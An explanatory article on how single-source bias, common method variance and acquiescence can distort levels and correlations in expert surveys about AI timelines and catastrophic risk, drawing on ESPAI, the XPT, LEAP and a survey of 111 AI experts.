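# Single-source survey bias in expert surveys on AI risk and timelines

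## What surveys of AI experts ask, and two ways an answer can mislead

Single-source survey bias is error that arises because the same people supply all the answers an analyst compares, usually in one questionnaire at one sitting. Organizational psychologists have studied it for decades, since much of their evidence comes from employees who rate both their managers and their own satisfaction on the same form. Surveys of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) have the same structure. Within about 15 minutes, one AI researcher estimates when machines will match human workers, how likely a catastrophe is and how much society should worry, and readers then compare these answers.

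Two figures from such surveys circulate widely: a 5% median chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad, and a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. Both come from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on "a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity". The odds of 10%, 20% and higher that alarmed the public in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), were individual researchers' estimates rather than survey results.

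### The 2023 survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, the team offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. When the survey closed on October 24, 2023, the team had responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those it had reached. The team estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes.

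The software gave each respondent a random subset of the questions. Each respondent forecast four of the 39 narrow tasks on the list, and only some were asked about human-level AI. This is the main reason some questions have fewer answers, though critics have sometimes assumed that people skipped them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that random assignment makes the people who saw each question a fair sample of all respondents.

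Questions about timing came in two formats. Half the respondents gave the probability of an event by certain future years (the fixed-years format), and the other half gave the years by which the event would reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). The choice of format changed the dates considerably. The team kept each person to one format to minimize confusion, so one person's answers can't be compared across the two formats.

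Surveys ask about "human-level AI" in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave FAOL the same chances by 2037 and 2116, although the two definitions seem to describe nearly the same event.

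The year 2047 is a less direct quantity than it looks. Every respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs (a gamma distribution, which covers only positive waiting times), giving for respondent *i* a function F_i(t), the probability that HLMI is feasible by year *t*. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

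The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 0.5. It can differ from the middle respondent's date because very early and very late expectations also affect the average. The forecast assumes that science continues without major disruption, and it concerns feasibility, not adoption. This last condition is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's instructions explicitly excluded it.

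The 5% is an ordinary median from a question put to all respondents. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean 9%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Each respondent later received one of three more direct questions, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians for these were 5%, 10% and 5%. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of this probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

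### Newer figures and other designs

All of these answers date from October 2023, before most of the AI systems now in use existed. Expectations were already changing. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey of experts, found a median date of around 2040–2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. In ESPAI, the date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 round, fourteen months later. Because the estimate can change that much in fourteen months, the 2023 answers are poor evidence of what researchers think three years later.

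AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but the results have been slow to appear. Its *FAQ*, written around October 2025, when the 2023 results were published in a journal, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the survey with the 2047 date as the most recent large one.

Newer surveys cover other questions or other people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also think that by then AI could take over at least four fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers think this about their own jobs. One company's employees are not a representative sample of the field, and they have unusual information and an unusual stake.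 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is a policy preference, so it cannot update the earlier estimates of 2047 and 5%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought experts together with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Grace and colleagues report that it included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. It was far smaller than ESPAI, but its participants exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts, whereas ESPAI respondents answer once and alone. Including superforecasters matters more than the difference in size, because they were chosen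 for past accuracy rather than knowledge of AI, which allows a comparison that a survey of AI authors cannot provide. The specialists saw a markedly higher risk from AI than the superforecasters did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the tournament's results, has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, an analyst can relate their answers in one month to their answers in another and see whether individuals change their minds. A comparison of two ESPAI rounds cannot separate a change of mind from a change in who took part. However, LEAP's monthly answers still come from the same people, so the data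 are still single-source even though they are collected over time.

### Levels and associations

Data are single-source when the same person supplies all the variables being compared. The term applies to a particular comparison, not to a whole survey. Grace and colleagues tested whether researchers with more citations gave different dates for HLMI, and found no significant effect. That comparison used two sources, because the citation counts came from public records and the dates came from the questionnaire. If they had compared each person's HLMI date with that person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, the comparison would have been single-source.

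Survey results are either levels or associations, and errors affect the two differently. A level is the typical answer to one question, such as a median year or a median probability. The 2047 and 5% figures are both levels. An association is the relation between answers to two questions. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that is zero when the answers show no straight-line relation.

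The table uses five invented researchers to show how the two differ. Each has a settled view on the number of years until HLMI and on the probability of an extremely bad outcome, and across the five these views are unrelated. The second column gives these views, and the other two columns show what the researchers might write down under two distortions.

| Respondent | Settled view | Every date 15 years later | Mood affects both answers |
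|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 years, 4% | 35 years, 4% | 10 years, 6% |
| B | 25 years, 7% | 40 years, 7% | 35 years, 5% |
| C | 30 years, 5% | 45 years, 5% | 30 years, 5% |
| D | 35 years, 3% | 50 years, 3% | 45 years, 1% |
| E | 40 years, 6% | 55 years, 6% | 30 years, 8% |
| Median | 30 years, 5% | 45 years, 5% | 30 years, 5% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |

First, if the wording of the timing question pushes everyone's date back by 15 years, the median is badly wrong. The correlation is still exactly zero, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change the differences between them.

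Now suppose the wording doesn't bias the answers but mood does. A and E are gloomy on the day, so they put HLMI ten years sooner and the risk two percentage points higher than they otherwise would. B and D are cheerful and do the reverse, and C is unaffected. The shifts cancel, so both medians and both means are correct. Yet an analyst would find a correlation of −0.62 between the HLMI date and the risk, and might well conclude that researchers who expect HLMI soon consider it more dangerous, although the settled views of these five people don't support that.

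Real distortions seldom affect only the median or only the correlation. A question that pushes some people's dates back further than others', for example, can distort both. But each effect needs its own evidence. An experiment in which two wordings produce different medians shows that the level depends on wording, but not whether correlations in the same data are too large, too small or about right. Likewise, an inflated correlation is no reason to think that the true median is above or below 5%.

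Some associations in published surveys are vulnerable to single-source bias. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is very similar among Anthropic staff and US workers. These people may well be reasoning sensibly from their own jobs to the economy. But a general tendency to answer questions about AI's power with large numbers would also produce a link, and could do so in both groups, so the similarity between the groups does little to show which explanation is right.

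A third way to use single-source data, besides relying on a level or a correlation, is to argue that a finding is solid because two questions drew the same answer. AI Impacts makes this argument for the 5% figure. Each respondent was asked two questions about extinction-like outcomes, drawn from four precise wordings. Because the medians were similar, AI Impacts calls the finding "robust across question variants".

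This argument combines two comparisons of unequal value. One compares answers from different people. Random groups received different versions of the direct extinction question, so their answers do test whether wording matters. The median was 5% for two of the three versions. The third asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI systems. That is one way the outcome in the broadest version could happen, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median was 10%. AI Impacts can fairly reply that both medians support "at least 5%", but the pattern does not suggest careful probability judgment.

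The other comparison is between each person's answers to two questions in the same sitting, one about good and bad outcomes and a later one about extinction. Someone who remembers writing 5% a few minutes ago can write it again without further thought. If all five invented researchers did this, the medians for the two questions would match, and the second question would have added no information. Matching answers could equally come from a firm, well-considered opinion or from a number the respondent made up on the spot and then repeated.

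Agreement between forecasters who use different methods deserves more weight. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency strengthens the evidence. It does to the extent that the methods are independent and the forecasters are not reading one another's forecasts.

### Who answers

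A more familiar criticism of ESPAI concerns the 85% of researchers who did not take part. Their absence could cause nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, argued that many AI researchers are not much concerned about risk, may therefore never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently.

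A survey's results can depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares ESPAI with a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered an adapted version of one of ESPAI's extinction questions. The audience's median before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the audience chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and their question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later. Still, the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, which probably accounts for much of the roughly tenfold gap.

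The evidence for ESPAI is fairly reassuring. Some 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce the overall figure. This does not quite settle the matter, because uninterested people who accept $50 to answer may differ from those who ignore the invitation. Grace and colleagues did find some differences between samples of respondents and non-respondents. For instance, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But most of the characteristics they checked showed no significant association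 with views on HLMI.

If all 18,459 researchers had answered, there would be no nonresponse bias, but each would still have given both a date and a probability of catastrophe in the same quarter of an hour, in the same mood and with the earlier answers fresh in memory. The five researchers in the table have a response rate of 100%, and their correlation is still −0.62. Additional respondents reduce sampling error, the chance variation that comes from questioning some people and not others. This gives a more precise estimate of what people write on this questionnaire, but if the questionnaire distorts their views, adding respondents doesn't correct the distortion.

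## Common method variance and the correlations it distorts

Common method variance is psychologists' term for variation that two measures share because they use the same method, not because the things measured are related. Mood had this effect on the five invented researchers, whose answers correlated although their settled views did not. Common method bias is the error that this shared variation causes in an estimated association. The variance can exist without the bias, because shared influences sometimes leave a correlation unchanged.

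*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) sorts the known sources of method bias into characteristics of the person answering, characteristics of the questions, the order and grouping of the questions, and the circumstances in which people answer. When one person answers every question in one sitting, the answers share at least the person and the circumstances.

### From a matrix to a catalogue of causes

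In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose an analyst measures how soon AI researchers expect powerful AI and how worried they are, first by questionnaire and then by having readers score the researchers' published writing. If the measures work, the questionnaire score for worry should correlate strongly with the score for worry in the published writing. If it correlates more strongly with the questionnaire score for timing, the questionnaire is probably contributing to that correlation.

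Such matrices also let statisticians estimate how much of the variance in people's answers (the average squared distance from the mean) comes from the trait the question is supposed to measure, from the method, and from random error. Cote and Buckley did this in 1987 for 70 published matrices from marketing, psychology, sociology, education and business. On average, they attributed 42% of the variance to the trait, 26% to the method and 32% to random error.

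A 2003 review by Philip Podsakoff and colleagues shifted attention to the causes of common method variance. They argued that answers given at one time may "coexist in short-term memory", and that a single sitting makes it easier for people to apply implicit theories, their prior beliefs about which things go together. Someone who believes that charismatic managers are effective may rate a charismatic manager as effective without having seen any results.

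The 2024 article updates this catalogue and defends its importance. Podsakoff and colleagues draw on earlier reviews of almost 13,000 articles in several disciplines, and report that on average almost 70% of the studies used a design open to the bias. This figure does not measure how many of the studies reached wrong results.

They also say the bias is likely to be worst when respondents have little experience thinking about the subject and when the questions are abstract or complex. Expert surveys about the long-run future of AI meet both conditions more fully than one might expect. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI researchers are used to difficult quantitative problems, which should help, but few have a well-developed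 answer before they see the questionnaire.

### Splitting an observed correlation

The variance shares determine how far an observed correlation can depart from the true one. Let T_x be the share of the variance in answer *x* that comes from the trait and M_x the share that comes from the method, and define T_y and M_y in the same way for answer *y*. Then

r = ρ × √(T_x × T_y) + m × √(M_x × M_y)

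where r is the correlation the analyst observes, ρ is the true correlation between the two traits, and m is the correlation between the method influences on the two answers.

The formula treats each answer as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, and assumes that these parts are unrelated to one another. Multiplying two such sums and averaging over all respondents leaves only the trait-times-trait and method-times-method products, because the products of unrelated parts average to zero. This assumption fails if people who really do expect catastrophe are also gloomier when they fill in forms, because trait and method then overlap and the formula cannot separate them.

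The formula fits the invented researchers exactly. Settled views accounted for 38% of the variance in their mood-affected answers and mood for the other 62%, with no random error. Their settled views on timing and risk were unrelated, so ρ = 0. Whenever mood raised their risk estimates, it also made their predicted dates earlier, so m = −1. The formula gives 0 × 0.38 − 1 × 0.62 = −0.62, the correlation in the table.

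With Cote and Buckley's averages for both answers, the formula becomes r = 0.42ρ + 0.26m. The next table applies it to several true correlations. The last column uses later estimates with less method variance. Lance and colleagues published these in 2010 from 18 matrices, attributing 40% of variance to trait, 18% to method and 42% to random error.

| True correlation (ρ) | Cote and Buckley, m = 1 | Cote and Buckley, m = 0.5 | Cote and Buckley, m = 0 | Lance and colleagues, m = 1 |
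|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If exactly the same method influences affect both answers (m = 1), two unrelated traits appear to correlate at 0.26, and a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.60. When the true correlation is about 0.45, the observed correlation equals it.

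In the bottom row, the correlation shrinks from 0.80 to an observed 0.60 because 58% of the variance in each answer comes from something other than the trait. The shared method makes the shrinkage smaller, since the observed correlation is only 0.34 when the two answers have unrelated method influences. So whether a shared method "inflates" the correlation depends on whether one compares it with 0.34 or 0.80.

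In 1988, Cote and Buckley compared the observed correlation with the one the same measures would have without method influences but with the same random error. A shared method raises the correlation if m is higher than this method-free correlation, lowers it if m is lower, and has no effect if they are equal. The formula gives the same rule. For example, when both answers have a method share of 26%, the observed correlation is a weighted average of the method-free correlation, with a weight of 74%, and m, with a weight of 26%.

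Method influences can also hide an association. If two traits truly correlate at 0.60 but the method pushes the answers in opposite directions (m = −1), the analyst would observe a correlation of 0.42 × 0.60 − 0.26, or about −0.01, and would conclude that the traits are unrelated. A near-zero correlation in single-source data therefore does not prove that two traits are unrelated.

### How large is it?

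Researchers have argued for decades about how serious a problem common method variance is. Podsakoff and colleagues hold that it is serious. Part of their evidence comes from seven studies that partitioned variance, including Cote and Buckley's and Lance's, in which method accounted for between 18% and 32% of the variance, with an average of 24%.

The other comes from published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Podsakoff and colleagues collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses and compared their values when one person rated both variables with their values when different people did. The same-source correlation was on average between 1.61 and 2.51 times as large, depending on whether the variables were favourable, such as job satisfaction, or unfavourable, such as burnout. The article reports these ratios as "inflation" of 161% to 251%, but 161% here means that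 the correlation was 61% higher, not 161% higher.

Collecting the two answers at different times made less difference. Across 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses, same-time correlations were 0.94 to 1.44 times as large as different-time ones. This matters for AI surveys because it suggests that much of what influences both answers stays with the person over time.

The sceptics' best-known statement is a 2006 paper by Paul Spector with the phrase "urban legend" in its title. The legend, in his view, is that using one method automatically inflates every correlation, though he did not deny that questionnaires distort answers. If filling in the same form were enough to make two answers correlate, all the answers on a form would correlate, and many do not. Podsakoff and colleagues themselves cite evidence that supports Spector here, a 2009 experiment by Weijters and colleagues in which questions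 about unrelated things correlated at just 0.04 when six items apart and 0.09 when side by side. Both figures are far below the 0.26 in the top row of the table.

Lance and colleagues accepted that method variance exists but argued that it does little harm on balance, because random error lowers correlations by about as much as the shared method raises them. With their shares, in the last column of the table, a true correlation of 0.30 is observed as 0.30. But the two errors cancel only near that value. If the true correlation is zero, random error has nothing to lower, and the analyst sees 0.18. Their argument is therefore useful when we already know that two things are related and want to know roughly how strongly. It doesn't help us find out whether they are related at all, which is usually the question with AI surveys.

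A third group of sceptics points to published studies. In 2022, Bozionelos and Simmering examined human resources research, where 59% of articles at least mentioned the bias, and concluded that the worry is exaggerated. Podsakoff and colleagues reply that this conclusion relies heavily on studies that tested for the bias with statistical checks too weak to find it. Almost 7% of the studies did not specify which test was used, and another 3.5% only looked over the table of correlations. The reply is convincing because a weak test that finds nothing is poor evidence that the bias is absent, but such a result is not evidence of a large bias either.

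In 2019 Spector and colleagues argued for what they called a measure-centric view, in which method variance belongs to particular measures and not to the questionnaire as a whole. On this view, each measure has its own contaminating influences, and method variance distorts a correlation only to the extent that the two measures share some of them. A 2004 study of 164 manufacturing plants by Ketokivi and Schroeder, one of the seven studies that Podsakoff and colleagues list, fits this view well. Managers rated their plant's performance in the market, and the method share was 4% for price, 20% for product image, 23% for product features and 25% for quality. According to the formula, a shared rater could add at most √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.10 to the correlation between price and quality, but up to 0.24 to the correlation between features and quality. Questions with checkable answers presumably leave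 less room for the rater's general attitude. In a survey of AI researchers, then, answers about years spent in the field should contain fairly little method variance, and much less than estimates of the probability of human extinction.

Podsakoff and colleagues now recommend research on the measure-centric view too, so the two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Their numbers can also be reconciled. If the true correlation is 0.30 and Cote and Buckley's shares apply, answers from different people would correlate at about 0.13. In the meta-analyses of favourable variables, answers from one person correlate 1.65 times as strongly, which requires an m of only about 0.3, not 1. With m at 0.3, two unrelated traits would appear to correlate at about 0.08, close to what Weijters and colleagues observed.

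This calculation generously assumes that the second person measures the trait as well as the first. Podsakoff and colleagues concede that outsiders have to infer beliefs and attitudes from behaviour. Some of the difference between same-source and different-source correlations therefore reflects poorer measurement by outsiders, and the bias may be even smaller. However, the estimates vary widely, and nobody estimated these shares from probabilities of human extinction. A spurious correlation of around 0.1 is a reasonable first guess for a single-source AI survey, and 0.26 is high but possible. Correlations of 0.5 or more are hard to attribute to this bias.

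### Familiarity and concern among 111 experts

These figures help interpret an association that AI safety researchers would like to be causal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field ran the survey as a project within the same fellowship.

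Respondents first rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from machine learning, such as logistic regression, and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Respondents then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

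Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Other pairs of questions showed a similar pattern. Of those at least fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

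Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 means one answer accounts for about 5% of the variance in the other. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

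### Prior thought and risk in ESPAI

Grace and colleagues found a similar association in the much larger sample of the 2023 ESPAI. On the direct extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, compared with 5% among those who had thought little or very little about them. On the broader question about the long-run effects of HLMI, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both groups.

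An appendix table in the published paper makes the association look far stronger, but readers should not rely on it because its figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median cannot be 5%. The shares also do not fit the overall result, in which 38% of respondents gave *at least* 10%. The table's two groups contain 1,734 people, and some 970 others answered the same question. For the overall share to be 38%, only 2–3% of those others could have given 10% or more, even though they had presumably thought more than one group and less than the other.

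The most likely explanation is that two cells were swapped. The table also shows 41% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely *good* outcomes more than a 10% chance. If 41% is the figure for bad outcomes and 71% the figure for good ones, the two groups together average 38%, as they should. A swap would also explain why those who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes a higher median (15% against 10%), which contradicts the table as printed. This is still a guess, so anyone using the figures should first check them against the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, which has its own table on prior thought, and the anonymized answers, which are public.

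If the printed shares are correct, the correlation between having thought a lot and giving a high probability of disaster is about 0.36. If the cells were swapped, it is about 0.07, which a shared questionnaire might produce between two unrelated answers. Until someone checks which is right, the medians of 9% and 5% are better evidence, and they show a modest difference.

### Does knowledge raise concern?

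Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, and that communication about AI safety should therefore begin with its basic concepts. To get from the correlation to this advice, one needs four premises:

1. Among AI experts in general, and not just in the sample, those who know more about AI safety are more concerned.
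2. The shared questionnaire did not produce the correlation.
3. No third factor, such as a choice of career, produces both the knowledge and the concern.
4. Knowledge influences concern, and not the other way round.

If all four hold, teaching sceptics the concepts should make them more concerned. Each premise has a rival explanation to overcome.

Selection makes it less certain that the results apply to experts in general, and career choice may be a third factor behind the correlation. Field's sample has both problems, because Field recruited safety researchers through a fellowship for people who already cared about the subject. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

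A group this small can still affect the overall correlation. Suppose the seven were as far above everyone else in familiarity with instrumental convergence as they were below them in agreement with the statement. That alone would produce a correlation of about −0.12 to −0.15, more than half of the −0.23 Field observed, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and reports average beliefs separately by profession as a partial safeguard. But the correlation pools the professions. Recalculating it without the safety researchers would be a simple and informative check.

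ESPAI is less exposed to this problem because it did not recruit through safety organizations. It is much better evidence on the first premise, and it supports a small association.

Shared method is a more complicated alternative explanation, because different influences would push Field's correlation in different directions. A tendency to choose high numbers, or to agree with any statement, would make people claim more familiarity and agree more that the risks are overstated, creating a positive correlation that would hide part of a real negative one. The wish to make a good impression would push the correlation in the negative direction, because someone answering a survey from an AI safety fellowship might claim to know the terms and also avoid dismissing the risks. An implicit theory that well-informed people take AI risk seriously would have the same effect.

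In Field's data, the most concerned respondents were slightly *less* familiar with the machine-learning terms. A general habit of overclaiming is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would have led them to claim knowledge of those terms too. They may still have wanted to look well informed about safety in particular. Combined with the effect of the seven safety researchers, a modest influence of that kind, about as large as the typical effect estimated above, would account for most or all of the −0.23.

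In ESPAI, respondents judge how much prior thought they have given the subject on the same questionnaire that asks for their risk estimates. People who put the risk of extinction at 20% may feel that they must have thought about it a good deal, while those who put it at 1% may remember thinking about it less. "A lot" of thought has no fixed meaning, so this answer can easily shift to fit a person's other answers.

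Reverse causation may be the most plausible rival explanation. People who worry about AI read about it and learn the vocabulary that way. Grace and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own result, noting that thinking more presumably improves predictions, but people may think a lot about the subject because they are concerned. The problem is worse with a term like "instrumental convergence", which few people encounter outside arguments that AI is dangerous, so knowing it is partly a sign of having sought out those arguments.

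Field's readings come closest to a direct test because they were assigned at random, so prior concern did not affect who read what. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no significant effect, and strongly contrasting texts drew similar responses. This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments readily changes experts' minds. The readings took less than five minutes, and months of study might have an effect that a short excerpt does not. Also, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a small shift.

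The machine-learning terms raise another problem for Field's advice. If the correlation with safety terms shows that ignorance of safety research makes people complacent, then by the same reasoning the weaker correlation with machine-learning terms should show that ignorance of machine learning makes people alarmed. Few people who accept the first inference would accept the second, even though both rely on the same respondents, rating scale and questionnaire.

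## Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with the question

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements, or to answer yes, regardless of their content. It is mainly a risk in agree–disagree questions, which ask people whether they share a stated opinion. Because it pushes people who have it toward agreement, it can raise the overall level of agreement as well as distort associations between answers.

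People also agree with a statement because they believe it or because they want to make a good impression, which psychologists call social desirability. Extreme responding, a habit of choosing the ends of a scale, makes mild agreement or disagreement look strong. To identify acquiescence, researchers also ask about the reverse of the statement. An acquiescent person agrees both that AI researchers should worry about catastrophe and that they need not. Sincere believers and people who want to look responsible agree with only the first statement, so this method can't tell those two groups apart.

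### Why people say yes

One explanation is politeness. In conversation, agreeing is easier than disagreeing, especially when the questioner seems to be an authority. If politeness were the only cause, acquiescence should be weak in online surveys of AI researchers, who answer alone and are often as senior as the people asking.

The other explanation does not depend on anyone seeing the answer. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, borrowing an idea from Spinoza, argued that people briefly accept a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert, Krull and Malone showed people definitions of unfamiliar words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false, and interrupted some of them with another task. The interrupted people were later more likely to remember false definitions as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false.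 Hasson and colleagues found in 2005 that this does not happen with every kind of statement, so acceptance is probably not as automatic as Gilbert thought. The account still fits surveys well, because a respondent who is hurried or has no settled view may read a plausible sentence, find nothing obviously wrong with it and tick "agree". This explanation is the more worrying one for these surveys because few AI researchers have thought much about the long-run questions they are asked.

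### What a reversed statement reveals

Suppose 78% of a group agree with a statement and 40% agree with its exact opposite. The two shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the group must have agreed with both.

A simple model shows what this does to the level. Let a share *y* of people agree with anything, let everyone else answer sincerely, and let *p* be the share who really hold the opinion, which is the same in both groups. The shares who agree with the statement (*a*) and with its opposite (*b*) are then

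a = y + (1 − y) × p

b = y + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Adding the two lines gives a + b = 1 + *y*, so *y* is 18%. Solving for *p* gives (0.78 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 73%. The yes-sayers raised the popular opinion by only five points, because most of them held it anyway, but they raised the unpopular one by 13 points, from 27% to 40%. In general the inflation is *y* × (1 − *p*), so acquiescence inflates figures for minority opinions the most. If some people reject everything, they offset the yes-sayers, and *y* measures only the difference in size between the two groups.

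Under the same model, acquiescence can also make unrelated opinions look related. If half the group holds each of two unrelated opinions, and a share *y* agrees with both statements regardless, the answers correlate at y / (1 + y), which is 0.15 when *y* is 18%. If one of the statements is reversed, acquiescence instead makes related opinions look less related than they are.

### How common it is

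In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured acquiescence with split-ballot experiments, which give random groups different versions of a question. About 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. By the model above, 17% were yes-sayers and 52% really blamed individuals. When a third group had to choose between the two views, 46% chose individuals. Agree–disagree wording may therefore favour a statement for reasons besides acquiescence, perhaps because it makes the opposing view less prominent.

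Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser put the average effect of acquiescence at about ten percentage points in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010). In seven of the studies they reviewed, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reverse, while 10% disagreed with both.

Willem Saris and colleagues (2010) used experiments within the European Social Survey to compare agree–disagree questions with questions that ask directly, for example, how often something happens or how important it is. The direct questions generally gave better measurements. This is a good reason to avoid agree–disagree questions, but it doesn't show how many people agree with everything, because translating an opinion into a degree of agreement also adds errors.

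Acquiescence tends to be stronger among people with less schooling, so it should be less of a concern in surveys of researchers, but it also varies by culture. Anne-Wil Harzing (2006) compared university students in 26 countries and found more acquiescence in collectivist societies, so higher education evidently does not remove the differences. Timothy Johnson and colleagues (2005) found the same link with collectivism in 19 countries, though the two studies' results conflict on whether hierarchical societies show more acquiescence or less. In the 2023 ESPAI, 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave their region of undergraduate study had studied in Asia.

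For AI researchers, then, 10% is a sensible guess and 17% a pessimistic one.

### Should researchers be concerned?

Field worded some of the nine statements in the survey of 111 experts in one direction and some in the other, which makes it possible to check for acquiescence. In the best-known result, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table has 77%). 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

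There is good reason to think many people sincerely believed both of these statements, which are not strict opposites. When asked about misconceptions, one of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not evil AI. Another pointed to slow structural harms such as inequality and fake news. Someone with these views can think both that talk of catastrophe is overblown and that researchers have something to worry about.

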